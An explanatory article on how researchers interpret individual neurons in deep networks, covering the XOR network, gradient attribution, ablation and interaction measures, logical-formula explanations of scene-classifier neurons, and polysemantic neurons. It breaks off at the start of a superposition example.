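# How individual neurons and groups of neurons divide the work in deep networks

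## What a neuron is and how its role is read from recordings

An artificial neural network is a function built from layers of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, combines them using a set of weights, and outputs one number. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are right, but no engineer decides what a particular neuron is for. Researchers have to work out each neuron's role afterwards, roughly as a physiologist would, by recording when the neurons fire, silencing some of them, and observing what goes wrong.

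Each of these steps can mislead. A neuron may fire on every picture of snow and still contribute nothing to the answer "ski resort". Another may look useless because a second neuron does the same job, so removing the first changes nothing. Conclusions about a neuron therefore depend a good deal on the method of measurement, and different methods can disagree even in a network of two neurons.

### Two neurons that compute XOR

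A feed-forward network passes information in one direction only, from the input through one layer after another to the output. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, also gives such networks their older name, multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs. A neuron in one of the layers computes

$$a = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers arriving from the layer before, $w$ the neuron's own list of weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The result $a$ is the neuron's activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a small case: inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 yield an activation of 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has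 weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its weighted sum comes to −3.018, so ReLU sets it to zero. A neuron "fires" when its activation is well above its resting value, which for a ReLU neuron is zero.

In convolutional networks, the usual design for images, "neuron" has a looser meaning. It usually refers to a filter that slides across the whole image and produces a map of activations, one for each position. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers call the filter a "channel" and keep "neuron" for a single position in the map.

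XOR, or "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The textbook's solution uses two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and outputs $h_1 - 2h_2$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | XOR | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

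The neuron $h_1$ fires whenever at least one input is on. $h_2$ fires only on (1,1), where its output weight of −2 cancels the 2 from $h_1$.

Neither neuron computes XOR, and no other single neuron could. A neuron's activation never falls as its weighted sum rises, so any threshold on the activation is also a threshold on the sum. To compute XOR, the sums for (0,1) and (1,0) would both have to be on one side of the threshold, with the sums for (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. This is impossible because the two pairs of sums have the same total, whatever the weights. Minsky and Papert published a proof of this limit in 1969, and according to the course chapter *The XOR Problem*, funding agencies took it as a sign that neural networks were a dead end.

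### The neurons of a language model

Large language models are transformers, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a transformer processes text. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"). The model then turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. A final linear layer gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

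The blocks do not overwrite one another's results. Each position has a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output of block $i$ and $m^{(i)}$ the output of its MLP layer. The sum starts from the token's own vector.

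An MLP layer is a small feed-forward network with one hidden layer, and its hidden units are the neurons of the language model. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, split the layer into its neurons. Leaving out the constants,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

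The input vector $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ fires. The neuron then adds its output vector $v_i$, scaled by $a_i$, to the residual stream. The scale $a_i$ changes with the input, but $v_i$ stays the same. In the XOR network, the output vectors are just the numbers 1 and −2.

This lets us calculate a neuron's direct effect on a prediction. If $e_w$ is the vector that the final layer uses to score token $w$, then neuron $i$ shifts the score of $w$ by $a_i(e_w \cdot v_i)$. The factor in brackets depends only on the weights, so we can list, without running the model, the tokens whose scores a neuron raises or lowers. The list covers only direct effects, but later layers also take the residual stream as input, and a neuron may affect the prediction mostly through them.

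Geva and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2, a language model whose smallest version has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of 120 randomly chosen neurons and recognised a concept in about 37% of those tokens, compared with 16% for random vectors. For the summed output of whole layers, the share was about 12%, excluding function words and punctuation. So some concepts that are hard to recognise in the summed output can be recognised in individual neurons, although the students could not name a concept for most of the neurons' tokens.

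Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two input vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives the activation as $\sigma(g_i \cdot x)$ times $u_i \cdot x$, and this product scales the output vector as before. Activations can now be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream.

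### Why the single neuron is a natural unit

A layer's activations form a vector, which can be described along any set of axes. The reason to prefer the axes that correspond to single neurons is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes clockwise by 45 degrees, the same vector has coordinates (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the axes along which ReLU is applied, and the network applies it along the neuron axes. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

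In theory, the residual stream has no such axes, because every layer reads from it and writes to it through a linear map. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated the stream of a small model, adjusted every weight matrix to match, and found that the model's loss barely changed. But in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, they found extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates. They tentatively attribute these to the Adam optimizer, a training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

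Some evidence suggests that neuron activations are a useful choice of axes. Arora and colleagues searched the model Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of parts that carries a behaviour, and the sets were about a hundred times smaller when the parts were neuron activations than when they were coordinates of the MLP layer's output. But *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) stresses that a privileged axis need not have a single meaning. A neuron can respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network stores more features than it has neurons, a hypothesis known as superposition.

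### Recording activations

The easiest evidence to gather comes from running the network over a dataset, storing every activation, and looking at the inputs on which a neuron fires most strongly. Feucht and Bau trace a variant to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 used gradients to construct the input that maximises a neuron's activation instead of searching for it among existing pictures.

The XOR network has only four possible inputs, so we can record its neurons on all of them, but the recording is still easy to misread. $h_1$ fires on three of the four inputs and most strongly on (1,1), where the network outputs 0. Someone who looked only at its top examples would take it for a detector of "both inputs on". Correlation can mislead too. The correlation between $h_1$ and the XOR value is exactly zero, while that of $h_2$ is about −0.58. Someone ranking neurons by correlation would keep $h_2$ and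 discard $h_1$, but the network can never output 1 without $h_1$.

Recordings show when a ReLU neuron is at zero and therefore adds nothing to the sum on that input. They also show which neurons fire together. They don't show whether the rest of the network uses the activity, or in which direction. For example, the column for $h_2$ would contain the same zeros and 1 whether the neuron's output weight was −2 or +2.

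### Estimating contributions by gradient

To bring in the effect on the output, choose a score $s$, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and compute for every neuron

$$\text{attribution} = a \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial a}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how much the score would drop if the activation went to zero. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all neurons, which makes the method attractive for models with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

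For the XOR network on (1,1), with the output as the score, the attribution is 2 × 1 = 2 for $h_1$ and 1 × (−2) = −2 for $h_2$. The two attributions add up to the output, 0, and show the cancellation that was not visible in the recording. The estimate is exact here because the output is linear in the two neurons. If we add a threshold at 0.5 after the output, so that the network returns 1 above it and 0 below, every gradient becomes zero because a tiny change in an activation never changes the result.

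Real networks have milder versions of that problem. Suppose a score is the sum of two activations, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. Slightly changing either one leaves the score at 1, so both get an attribution of zero, even though removing both would reduce the score to 0. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that gradient estimates of a removal's effect miss this kind of backup entirely.

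Refinements help in part. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient as an activation moves from a baseline to its actual value. This corrects the estimate for a single neuron whose effect has levelled off, but not for two neurons that back each other up if only one of their activations changes. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the network at their values on the current input and takes the gradient of the resulting linear approximation. RelP needed one backward pass, while their Integrated Gradients needed ten. The approximation can misrepresent the original network, and they tested the neurons it selected by ablating them in the unmodified model.

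### Ablation and the measure of damage

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with something uninformative and runs the rest of the network as usual. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. For XOR with the cut at 0.5 it gives these outputs:

| Network | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4/4 |
| without $h_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3/4 |
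| without $h_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2/4 |
| without both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |

If a neuron is seldom or never zero, some of the damage from setting it to zero comes from giving the rest of the network input unlike anything in training. Arora and colleagues therefore prefer mean ablation, which fixes the neuron at its average over a dataset and so removes only its variation from input to input. The choice between zero and mean ablation can change the result. The average of $h_1$ is 1, and holding it there produces the outputs 1, 1, 1 and −1, of which three are correct, compared with two under zero ablation. The average of $h_2$ is 0.25, a value it never takes, and holding it there puts (0,1) and (1,0) exactly on the cut.

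Counting correct answers is a coarse measure, especially for a language model that spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens. The usual alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact model's probabilities $P$ and the ablated model's probabilities $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to outcomes that $P$ considers likely.

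KL divergence can be applied to XOR by using $4y - 2$ as the logit for the answer 1, where $y$ is the output. This puts the cutoff between the two answers at even odds. With natural logarithms, removing $h_2$ then gives a divergence of 4.92 on (1,1) and zero on the other inputs, an average of 1.23. Removing $h_1$ gives an average of 0.97, which includes 0.83 on (1,1), even though the answer there stays correct and only becomes more certain. KL divergence therefore ranks $h_2$ as the more important neuron, because removing it makes the network very confident of a wrong answer, while accuracy ranks $h_1$ higher. The scale of the logit is arbitrary, and a different one would change these figures.

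Researchers disagree about whether that should count as damage. Chen and colleagues, who use both measures, report that some researchers favour KL divergence because it covers the whole distribution, while others prefer accuracy because KL divergence gives weight to vocabulary irrelevant to the task. The difference also appears outside toy cases. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) reports that on the tokens where removing an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small hurt most, the KL divergence was 0.414, yet the layer had boosted the correct token only by a factor of 1.15.

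Ablating a neuron can show that it makes a difference when the rest of the network is left in place. Finding out what the neuron responds to requires a recording. If ablating it does no damage, that is only weak evidence that the neuron does nothing.

### Complementary and redundant pairs

To find out how two neurons divide their work, one has to remove them separately and then together. Their interaction is

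$$\psi = s(\text{intact}) - s(\text{without } i) - s(\text{without } j) + s(\text{without both})$$

For XOR with accuracy as the score, this comes to 4/4 − 3/4 − 2/4 + 2/4 = +1/4. Rearranged, $\psi$ is the damage from removing $i$ plus the damage from removing $j$, minus the damage from removing both. It is positive when removing both does less damage than the two single removals added together, which is characteristic of complementary neurons, those that do different parts of one job. In XOR, once $h_1$ is removed, $h_2$ has nothing left to cancel, so removing it too does not lower accuracy further.

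If $h_2$ has a twin with the same inputs and output weight, the output on (1,1) becomes 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, which is still below the cut, and the network gets all four answers right. It still does if either twin is removed. If both are removed, it fails on (1,1), so the interaction of the twins is 4/4 − 4/4 − 4/4 + 3/4 = −1/4. The twins are redundant neurons because they can replace each other, and removing both does more harm than the two single removals combined. Someone who ablated only one neuron at a time would conclude that neither twin has a role.

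*Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2025), a study of cooperating neuron groups, gives the formula for $\psi$ with an explanation that seems to be the wrong way round. Its appendix interprets a positive value as synergy, meaning that removing both neurons harms the score more than the two single removals combined. By the algebra above, a positive value means that joint removal does less harm than that. The main text puts a minus sign in front of the expression, so positive values do correspond to greater joint harm, but redundant neurons are the ones that produce this pattern. This can be checked with a score equal to the product of two activations, which clearly needs both neurons but gets a negative value from the version with the minus sign.

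The value of $\psi$ also depends on the score used. On the XOR output before thresholding, $\psi$ is zero for every input because the two neurons' contributions add, and the +1/4 arises only from the threshold. The score that Chowdhury and colleagues define is also a linear readout taken directly after the layer, so as written it should give zero for any two neurons in that layer. The non-zero values they report presumably come from a nonlinearity that the formula omits. A positive $\psi$ can also mislead, because accuracy that has already fallen to chance has little room to fall further. The positive sign in the XOR case does not depend on this limit, since it remains when damage is measured by KL divergence. Removing both neurons then gives a divergence of 0.76, less than removing $h_1$ alone, and the interaction is about +1.44.

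Chen and colleagues describe the same relations as logic gates. In an AND gate the receiving part of the network needs all its senders, in an OR gate any one of them is enough, and in an ADDER each contributes its own share. With two senders and an effect of 1 for each, the interactions are +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER. To find the backups that removal misses, they start from a run on an altered input, where the behaviour is absent, and restore the original activations one at a time. Restoring one member of an OR gate brings the effect back, but restoring one member of an AND gate does nothing, so this method misses the AND gates that removal detects.

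### Composition within a neuron and across neurons

A single neuron can respond to a combination of things. The neuron $h_2$ fires on "$x_1$ and $x_2$", and a neuron in an image network might fire on water that is not blue. This is composition within a neuron, and a thorough recording of that neuron can reveal it.

"One input but not both" is also a combination, but neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ detects it alone. The output computes it by combining the two, which is composition across neurons. The term also covers later neurons that build on the outputs of earlier ones. To find such joint codes, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) factors recorded activations into patterns of neurons that fire together, then multiplies each pattern by the output weights to see what it adds to the residual stream. The multiplication is needed because neurons that fire together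 can cancel in the output. In the XOR network, the two neurons fire together only when both inputs are on, with activations of 2 and 1, and that pattern adds 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0 to the output.

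## Neurons described by logical formulas in a scene classifier

To find out whether a neuron responds to a combination such as "water that is not blue", researchers need records of where the neuron fires and where water and blue appear, and a way to compare them. Image classifiers suit this well because researchers can lay a convolutional neuron's activation map over the image and see what is in the areas where the neuron fires.

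### One label per neuron

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method that later work extended. The method requires images in which people have already marked what is where, so the researchers merged several existing datasets into one called Broden. It has labels for objects, parts of objects, materials, colours, textures and whole scenes. Most object and part labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

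Bau and colleagues ran the network on all the pictures and found, for each neuron, the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They counted everything above that level as firing. After enlarging the neuron's coarse map to the size of the picture, they compared it with the area of each labelled concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}(n, C) = \frac{|M_n \cap C|}{|M_n \cup C|}$$

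Here $M_n$ is the set of positions where neuron $n$ fires and $C$ is the set of positions that have the concept, both over the whole dataset. The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The concept with the highest score became the neuron's label, and the neuron counted as a detector for it if the score was above 0.04.

That cutoff is less lenient than it looks, because even neurons chosen as examples score far below 1. The project page of Bau and colleagues shows neurons for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, with IoUs from about 0.09 to 0.29. The activation threshold keeps scores down. If buildings cover 5% of all positions, a neuron that fires at 0.5% of positions can reach an IoU of at most 0.1 for "building", even if it never fires on anything else.

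Human raters looked at pictures with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people, counting only neurons that people could describe at all. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there.

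Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Earlier research had suggested that the two were equally easy to interpret. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotation kept all the information but spread it over new axes, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In this layer at least, single neurons match human concepts much better than random mixtures do.

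The method still allows only one concept per neuron. One neuron in another network, GoogLeNet, responded to both horses and dogs, so a single label has to leave one of them out.

### From labels to formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the threshold and the score but replaced the single label with a logical formula. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained on the Places365 dataset to sort photographs into scene categories such as "corridor" or "swimming hole". Their formulas could combine any of 1,105 labelled concepts using AND, OR and NOT.

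A formula can score higher than a single concept. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 positions, "water" covers 12, and 6 positions are in both sets. The union has 10 + 12 − 6 = 16 positions, so the IoU is 6/16, or 0.375. Now suppose that 4 of the 12 water positions are blue and that the neuron fires at none of them. "Water AND NOT blue" covers the other 8 water positions, including all 6 where the neuron fires. The union shrinks to 12 and the IoU rises to 6/12, or 0.5.

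OR works in the other direction, by adding positions. If "river" covers 3 new positions and the neuron fires at 2 of them, the formula "(water AND NOT blue) OR river" covers 11 positions and shares 8, which gives 8/13, or about 0.62. In general, an OR term raises the score whenever

$$\frac{\text{new positions where the neuron fires}}{\text{new positions where it is silent}} > \text{current IoU}$$

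This condition is easy to meet when the current IoU is low. At 0.059, the average for single labels in this network, a new concept raises the IoU even if it adds 16 positions where the neuron is silent for every one where it fires. The association between the concept and the neuron can be quite loose, but there has to be one, because a neuron that fires at 0.5% of positions would by chance fire at only one in 200 of the concept's positions.

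Mu and Andreas used beam search because there are too many formulas to try them all. With three ways to attach a new concept (OR, AND, and AND NOT), there are about 12 billion chains of three concepts, counting each order separately. Beam search starts from the best single concepts, extends them with every available concept, keeps the 10 formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats. It scores roughly 33,000 candidates per round, but it discards formulas that start badly, even if adding more concepts would have made them good.

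### What the formulas showed

Neuron 106 is the clearest case of a misleading single-concept label. Its best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The longest formula includes bullrings, pitches, baseball fields, and volleyball, tennis and badminton courts, and excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas conclude that the neuron detects sports fields in general, except football fields.

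Over the whole layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. Part of this rise is weak evidence about the neurons, because allowing longer formulas can never lower the score if the search keeps the best formula found so far. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that length alone can raise the score. The IoU also doesn't measure whether the concepts in a formula belong together, which matters more.

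Mu and Andreas therefore read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons and looked at the pictures. They judged that 88 of the neurons, or 69%, responded to a meaningful combination, and sorted them into three groups:

| Kind of combination | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent abstraction: the words are related | 50 | towers; bathrooms |
| Visual abstraction without a shared word | 28 | "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" (vertical rails) |
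| Specialisation: one thing but not another | 10 | "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" |

The other 31% of neurons fire for at least some unrelated concepts. Neuron 21, for example, responds to bookcases and fire stations. Superposition is one proposed reason why a single neuron responds to unrelated concepts.

The boundary between the 28 neurons in the middle row and the unrelated 31% depends on what a person notices in the pictures. A cradle, a bus and a fire escape seem unrelated until someone notices that they all have rails. In the paper's uncurated list of neurons, "slum OR toilet OR pantry" is classed as a visual abstraction, "debris", while "courthouse OR throne room OR ballroom" is classed as a mixture of columns and chandeliers. Another reader could well have sorted these two the other way. The 69% is a reasonable estimate of how often careful readers find a common theme, but I would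 not rely on its exact value.

When each neuron was described by a single concept, 15 were labelled "pool table" and 12 "house", which suggested a lot of duplication in the layer. With three concepts per formula, 97% of the formulas were unique, and with ten, all of them were. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of specialisation. But some of the 15 "pool table" neurons could still be redundant, because with billions of possible formulas, two neurons with nearly the same firing map could easily get different ones.

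### Word-spotting neurons in a sentence model

Mu and Andreas applied the same search to a language model and got a very different result. The model was trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. It encodes the two sentences with a recurrent network, which reads them word by word, then passes the combined encodings through two layers of 1,024 neurons. Mu and Andreas studied the second layer.

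Each sentence pair counted as one position, as a pixel does in an image. The concepts described whether a common word or a part of speech occurs in the premise or in the hypothesis, and how many words the two sentences share. An added operator stood for a word's five nearest neighbours in meaning. A neuron counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero, and the analysis left out neurons that fired on fewer than 500 of the 10,000 test pairs.

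Many of the remaining neurons follow shallow rules of thumb. One fires when "man" is in the premise but missing from the hypothesis, and pushes the model towards "contradiction". Another fires when the premise and hypothesis share most of their words, and pushes towards "entailment". Neuron 39 fires mainly when the hypothesis contains "nobody", with an IoU of 0.465, far above what is typical in the scene classifier. These rules have little to do with inference, but they often work on the training data, where hypotheses with "nobody" or "sleeping" tend to be contradictions.

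For each neuron, Mu and Andreas measured the whole model's accuracy on the inputs where that neuron fires, then correlated this accuracy with the neuron's IoU. The correlation was 0.31 in the scene classifier, so the model tended to do better when well-explained neurons were active. It was −0.60 in the sentence model, which tended to do worse when such neurons were active. Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the available concepts, which suit scene classification but not inference. Recognising a bed helps the model recognise a bedroom, but a neuron that a few words can summarise is probably missing what inference requires.

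The correlations do not show that the neurons cause the good or bad performance. A bathroom neuron may fire mostly on pictures that are easy for the network anyway. Ablation is needed to test whether removing a well-explained neuron affects performance more than removing a poorly explained one.

### Changing the picture to change the prediction

A formula that describes a neuron correctly should let us predict what happens when the input changes. Both layers in the study feed into the final classification almost directly, so the weight from a neuron to a class shows whether the neuron raises or lowers that class's score. Mu and Andreas picked neurons with large weights and suspicious formulas, then edited the inputs by hand to make what they call "copy-paste" examples.

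The neuron for non-blue water contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole". Making the water in a swimming-hole picture blue changed the prediction to "grotto". Another neuron responds to clean rooms but also to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". If the pasted image was too small, the prediction didn't change. Pasting a cradle into a street produced "fire escape" less reliably than the igloo produced "clean room".

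In the sentence model, the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" entails the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking". Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the premise neither entails nor contradicts. The model classified this pair as a contradiction, as expected from the formula for neuron 39.

These are good tests of whether a formula is useful, since the edits follow from it and the predictions change in the expected direction. They are weaker tests of what one neuron does, because editing the picture affects every neuron that responds to the edited part. The blue-water trick also worked on several other networks, which do not contain that neuron. Mu and Andreas think those networks learned the same bias from the training data. The igloo trick did not work on the other networks, so it probably exploits something particular to this ResNet-18.

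A similar objection applies to the whole family of methods. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that Network Dissection leaves open whether a neuron plays the functional role its label suggests. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues investigated this by removing neurons. Mu and Andreas also caution against treating their formulas as causal proof.

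### Unexplained firing and weaker activations

An IoU of 0.099 suggests that much of a neuron's firing lies outside the area its formula describes, but we can't work out how much from the score alone, because it also drops when the formula covers places where the neuron is silent. La Rosa and colleagues separated these two effects by measuring activation coverage, the share of a neuron's firing that falls inside the formula's area. For three-concept formulas in the last layer of ResNet-18, the average was 0.15, compared with 0.14 for single labels, so the formulas still left about 85% of the strongest firing unexplained.

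All these figures cover only the top 0.5% of activations. A neuron also sends its weaker activations to the next layer, and in preliminary experiments La Rosa and colleagues found that the network uses several ranges of activation in its decisions. They used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a separate three-concept formula for each range.

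The average IoU over the five ranges was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for the earlier method and 0.05 for single labels. This looks like a large improvement, but nearly all of it comes from the weakest activations:

| Range of activations | Mean IoU | Activation coverage | Ranges with only a default formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 1% |
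| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0% |

The last column is the reason for caution, because in the weakest range the search usually ended with a formula such as "black OR blue OR grey", and La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of formula from untrained networks. Weak activations and common colours both cover large parts of the pictures, so they overlap whether or not the neuron has learned anything. In the strongest range, which is wider than the old top 0.5%, the IoU was about the same as before and coverage rose only to 0.22.

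The middle ranges are more informative. Some neurons become more specific as they fire more strongly, such as neuron 455, which responds to streets in increasingly particular settings. Neuron 368 instead responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and judged that about 85% respond to unrelated things somewhere in their full range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found in the top range. They call this judgement subjective, and their test is stricter because a neuron counts as specialised only if the formulas for all five ranges are related. Even so, a neuron that looks specialised from its strongest examples may well respond to other things when it fires more weakly.

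The wider study needed a faster search to be practical. The faster search uses the size and outline of each labelled area to estimate the highest IoU a candidate formula could reach, and skips candidates whose estimate is too low for them to be chosen. On the original task, this cut the number of formulas that needed exact scoring from about 40,000 per neuron to 129, and the time from about an hour to under two minutes.

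### Better searches and more words

Beam search may miss good formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin (*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, 2026, first posted in November 2025) tested this with a search guaranteed to find the best formula of up to three concepts, provided that each concept occurs once and the formula grows by one concept at a time. For each unfinished formula, they calculate an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach and a lower limit on the IoU that its best extension will reach. They can discard a formula and all its extensions if its upper limit is below another formula's lower limit. On the Broden labels, this search took 5,768 seconds per neuron, about as long as the original beam search, which took 5,929 seconds.

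Beam search missed the optimal formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161, another image classifier. The loss in score was small. Among the ResNet-18 neurons where the two searches disagreed, the mean IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal formulas. A weak search is therefore not the main reason for the low scores, at least for short formulas.

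A formula can still give a wrong impression of a neuron. For one neuron, beam search produced "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no examples of ball pits in dining rooms, so it can't be used to check this. The optimal search produced "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but doesn't imply that exception.

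The problem may also lie in the vocabulary. No search can return a concept that nobody has labelled, as the neuron for vertical rails shows, and labelling pictures pixel by pixel is expensive. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (November 2025), La Rosa and Gilpin replaced the human annotators with a segmentation model, a network that marks the regions of a picture matching any words it receives. The user supplies a list of concepts and can add to it after seeing the results.

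The comparison used a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and the same list of concepts. In the strongest range, the model's labels gave a mean IoU of 0.079 and coverage of 0.214, compared with 0.070 and 0.183 for human labels. The automatic labels were therefore good enough to replace the human ones here, but the formulas still left nearly four fifths of the strongest firing uncovered.

The advantage was larger for a network trained to identify bird species, where the method had no suitable human labels. La Rosa and Gilpin wrote a list of species, colours and body parts. Formulas based on this list reached an IoU of 0.077 in the strongest range, compared with 0.052 for formulas based on the human-labelled scene pictures and 0.029 for those based on a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary. With the scene pictures, one neuron in the bird network matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, higher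 than any of the featured examples in Network Dissection, although pool tables are irrelevant to identifying birds. A high IoU can evidently come from testing a network on pictures unlike those it was trained on. When 100 people rated from 1 to 5 how many of a formula's concepts were relevant to the bird task, formulas from the written list scored 4.30 and those from the scene labels 1.51.

However, more flexible labels make the descriptions less stable. On the scene classifier, the human and automatic labels led to the same concepts only 56% of the time in the strongest range. Some of the differences are trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what is probably the same object. Others are errors by the segmentation model, which often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines. In some cases, neither list had a word for the visual pattern the pictures shared. For one neuron that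 had been described with "trade name", La Rosa and Gilpin added words for shops and shop windows, reran the search, and got a formula with a higher IoU, although the neuron's activations had not changed.

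## The cat-and-car neuron and the dispute over how many jobs a neuron has

In the scene classifier, a neuron that seemed to respond to a jumble of cradles, buses and fire escapes turned out to respond to vertical rails. A neuron can appear to have several jobs because no one has thought of a name for what its inputs have in common. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and much of the argument goes back to one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. For six years it was the standard example of a neuron with unrelated jobs. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the neuron famous, argued that it has only one job. His essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes the same claim about most neurons in modern language models.

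### A car detector and a puzzling neighbour

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, tried to read a network's algorithms directly from its weights. One example was a car detector in InceptionV1, which builds on neurons in the previous layer that detect windows, wheels and car bodies. In a convolutional network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, so the grid shows where each part has to be. Windows raise the car neuron's activation in the upper part of its field of view and lower it in the lower part, while wheels have the opposite effect. The neuron therefore combines the outputs of simpler detectors to fire for windows above wheels.

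The car detector fed into a set of neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded that the network had spread its representation of cars across these neurons, and that later neurons could recover it from their combined activity.

The same network contains neuron 4e:55, number 55 in the layer called 4e. It responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to the original description quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Mu and Andreas found that 31% of the scene-classifier neurons they inspected also responded to unrelated concepts.

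Polysemantic neurons make it hard to read circuits from weights. A strong connection from a wheel detector to a car detector is easy to interpret, but one from 4e:55 could mean that the next neuron detects cats, cars, or something else that the two share.

### Three features in two units

The leading explanation for why training would produce such a neuron has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied the idea in 2022 with networks small enough to analyse completely.

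Take three features, each either absent (0) or present (1), and a layer of only two units. The units are linear, so they can also hold negative values. Each feature gets its own direction in the plane, at 120 degrees to the others:

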